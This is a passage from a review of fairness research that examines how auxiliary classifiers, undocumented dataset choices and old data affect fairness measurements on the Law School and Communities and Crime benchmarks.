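Some papers, such as *FairReweighing*, measure fairness with an auxiliary classifier, which estimates each case's group from the model's prediction. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, tested how much the choice of classifier matters. Their measure for parity is the average over all cases of

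[P(A = 1 | f(X)) / P(A = 0 | f(X))] × [P(A = 0) / P(A = 1)].

Under demographic parity, the prediction reveals nothing about the group, so the value is 1 for every case.

They trained 22 prediction models on each dataset and scored each model's fairness with five different classifiers. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores from logistic regression and those from each of the other four.

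| Auxiliary classifier | Law School | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lasso | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Kernel, Gaussian | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Kernel, polynomial | 0.15 | −0.35 |

Ridge and lasso are logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and the penalty makes little difference when the only input is a prediction. The kernel classifiers can fit curves, and on Communities and Crime their rankings have no detectable relation to those from logistic regression. With 22 models, correlations between about −0.42 and 0.42 are not statistically significant, so the correlation of −0.35 is not evidence that the rankings are reversed.

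The correlations are also unstable. Almajed and colleagues compared logistic regression with the polynomial classifier in two experiments, and the correlation for separation on Communities and Crime was −0.07 in one and 0.69 in the other.

One cause is the ratio in the formula. If the groups are equal in size and the classifier's probability for a town rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, the town's value rises from 999 to 9,999, so a few such towns can dominate the average. For a ridge regression model of crime, 112 towns had probabilities above 0.999, and the measure was 79.78, which would indicate gross unfairness. Capping the probabilities at 0.999 lowered it to 46.17, capping them at 0.99 lowered it to 8.19, and capping them at 0.9 lowered it to 0.94, which would indicate almost perfect fairness for the same predictions.

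Almajed and colleagues also simulated 40 datasets for which they could calculate the correct value. In the ten with the widest gaps, the correlation with the correct value was 0.96 for logistic regression and −0.21 for the polynomial classifier. This result may not justify continuing to use logistic regression, because the simulation favours it. Both groups followed normal curves with the same spread, which makes the logarithm of the ratio a straight line, the form that logistic regression fits. Predicted crime rates are unlikely to follow such regular curves.

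The problem doesn't affect the KS distance, which needs no classifier. *FairReweighing* averages logarithms, which also reduces the problem's effect, because multiplying a ratio by ten changes its logarithm by only 2.3. Separation with a numerical target is hard to measure without an auxiliary model, so papers should at least report results from more than one such model.

### Undocumented choices and unstable rankings

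Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 classification experiments from 142 publications, including 12 on each of the two datasets. Of the 262 with a prediction task, the input columns were unclear in half, the target in 16% and the protected attribute in 9%. Source code was available for only 39% of all 280. These percentages are not broken down by dataset, but several Law School papers have row counts that cannot be traced to a stated filter.

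Law School papers often reduce race to two groups, which can change the measured gap between groups considerably. The study's two detailed examples concern other datasets, so they apply here only by analogy. One is COMPAS, which records six racial groups. Of the 59 COMPAS publications that explained how they handled race, 38 dropped some groups, 20 merged some, and one kept them all. Only two groups remained in 53 of the 59.

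In the other example, nine articles used the Bank Marketing data, a record of a Portuguese bank's sales calls, in seven different ways. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven versions. The average correlation between versions was 0.75 when they ranked the models by predictive performance, but 0.04 when they ranked them by fairness. The fairest model in one version could therefore be among the least fair in another.

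Part of that disagreement is expected, because some versions protect age and others protect job or marital status, and a model that is fair by age may not be fair by marital status. The fairness measure also used only the customers who accepted the bank's offer. Rankings by demographic parity, which uses every customer, were more stable. Most fair regression papers on Law School and Communities and Crime report demographic parity, so their rankings may be steadier than you would expect from the 0.04.

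*Bias Begins with Data* provides direct evidence through FairGround, a corpus of 44 datasets that includes two versions each of Law School and Communities and Crime. The paper compares seven fairness methods and an uncorrected logistic regression on 136 scenarios, each a dataset combined with one or more protected attributes. With five splits per scenario, there were 5,440 models. No method was best in every scenario, and many corrections changed the scores by 0.01 or less.

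They also searched for scenarios that would make a varied test collection. Starting from one scenario, they kept adding the one in which the methods' effects had the lowest average correlation with those in the scenarios already chosen, and stopped when no remaining average was below zero. Three of the 22 scenarios they chose come from the two datasets:

- Communities and Crime, with the share of Asian residents as the protected attribute
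- the unnormalized release, with the share of residents aged 12 to 21
- Law School, with gender

A method's success in other settings was a poor guide to its success in these three scenarios, and success in these scenarios should also be a poor guide to success elsewhere. But a search for low correlations will find some that are low by chance, and none of the three scenarios compares Black and white people.

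FairGround covers only classification. For these tests, the software turned every target into a yes-or-no outcome and every protected attribute into a majority and a minority, so the rankings don't measure how well rank averaging or other regression methods perform. The two Communities and Crime tables have 1,993 and 2,214 rows, each one fewer than the original, probably because the loading code reads the first town as a row of column names.

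The corpus offers some guidance on when a result might carry over. Its developers trained random forests to predict each method's effect from a dataset's characteristics. For equalized odds, one characteristic mattered for all seven methods: how well the other columns predict the protected attribute. By that standard, results on Communities and Crime are more relevant to datasets with many proxies for race, and results on the Law School data are more relevant to datasets with few.

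### Old data and no decision

Both datasets describe the United States of more than thirty years ago. The LSAT's scale has changed since then, so applying a model trained on the old scores to a present-day applicant would require converting between the two scales.

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) argued for replacing another old benchmark, Adult, which comes from a 1994 census survey. Models trained on Adult predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the survey, 76% of people earned less than that, as did 88% of Black people and 89% of women. Models therefore look unusually accurate for Black people and women, since predicting a low income for them is usually right. When Ding and colleagues varied the cut-off, requiring parity between groups reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. This evidence is about Adult, but the crime cut-offs that researchers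 apply to Communities and Crime are no less arbitrary.

Ding and colleagues also built new prediction tasks from census surveys of 2014 to 2018. When models were trained in one state and tested in another, their accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall unpredictably. Fairness was more stable over time than accuracy. This gives some support for using old data, but the surveys span only five years, and the Law School and Communities and Crime data are about thirty-five years old. Random splits of Communities and Crime put towns from the same state in both the training and test sets, so they don't test how a model would do in a new state. Researchers could test this by using the dataset's state column to train on some states and test on the others.

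The new tasks have yes-or-no targets, but researchers could also use the data for fair regression, because income and commuting time are numbers and the accompanying software lets researchers define their own tasks. The data have over a million rows and, because the survey is compulsory, fewer missing people than the Law School study. So far, the new data have not replaced the old benchmarks. In papers from two 2023 conferences, Simson and colleagues counted 10 uses of the new data, 13 of Adult, 5 of Communities and Crime and 4 of Law School.

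*It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, raises a more fundamental objection, that crime data mean little without their context. The paper discusses COMPAS and similar data on defendants awaiting trial, so this objection too applies here by analogy. The pretrial datasets record re-arrests, not re-offending, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol. They show outcomes only for defendants whom a judge released. Even a fair score need not lead to fair decisions, because judges can ignore it and each jurisdiction sets its own thresholds. The predicted chance of re-arrest for a "high-risk" person ranged from 10% to 42% across scoring systems.

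The point about measurement applies to Communities and Crime, whose target is recorded crime. It is weaker for bar passage, which is itself the outcome of interest because graduates need it to practise. The point about selection applies to the Law School data, which show outcomes only for students whom a school admitted. COMPAS comes from a system in which a judge has to rule on each case, but the Communities and Crime data are not tied to any decision based on a town's predicted crime rate, so we can't say whether equal predictions would help or harm residents.

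Developers of fair regression methods can reply that they use the two tables to check an algorithm, not to advise a police department or a law school. This is a good defence of a claim about how the algorithm performs on a table, such as "our method reaches the same KS distance with less error", but it does not support a claim that the method would treat applicants or residents fairly. Testing that would require data from an organisation that makes decisions about such people, including what later happened to those it turned away.
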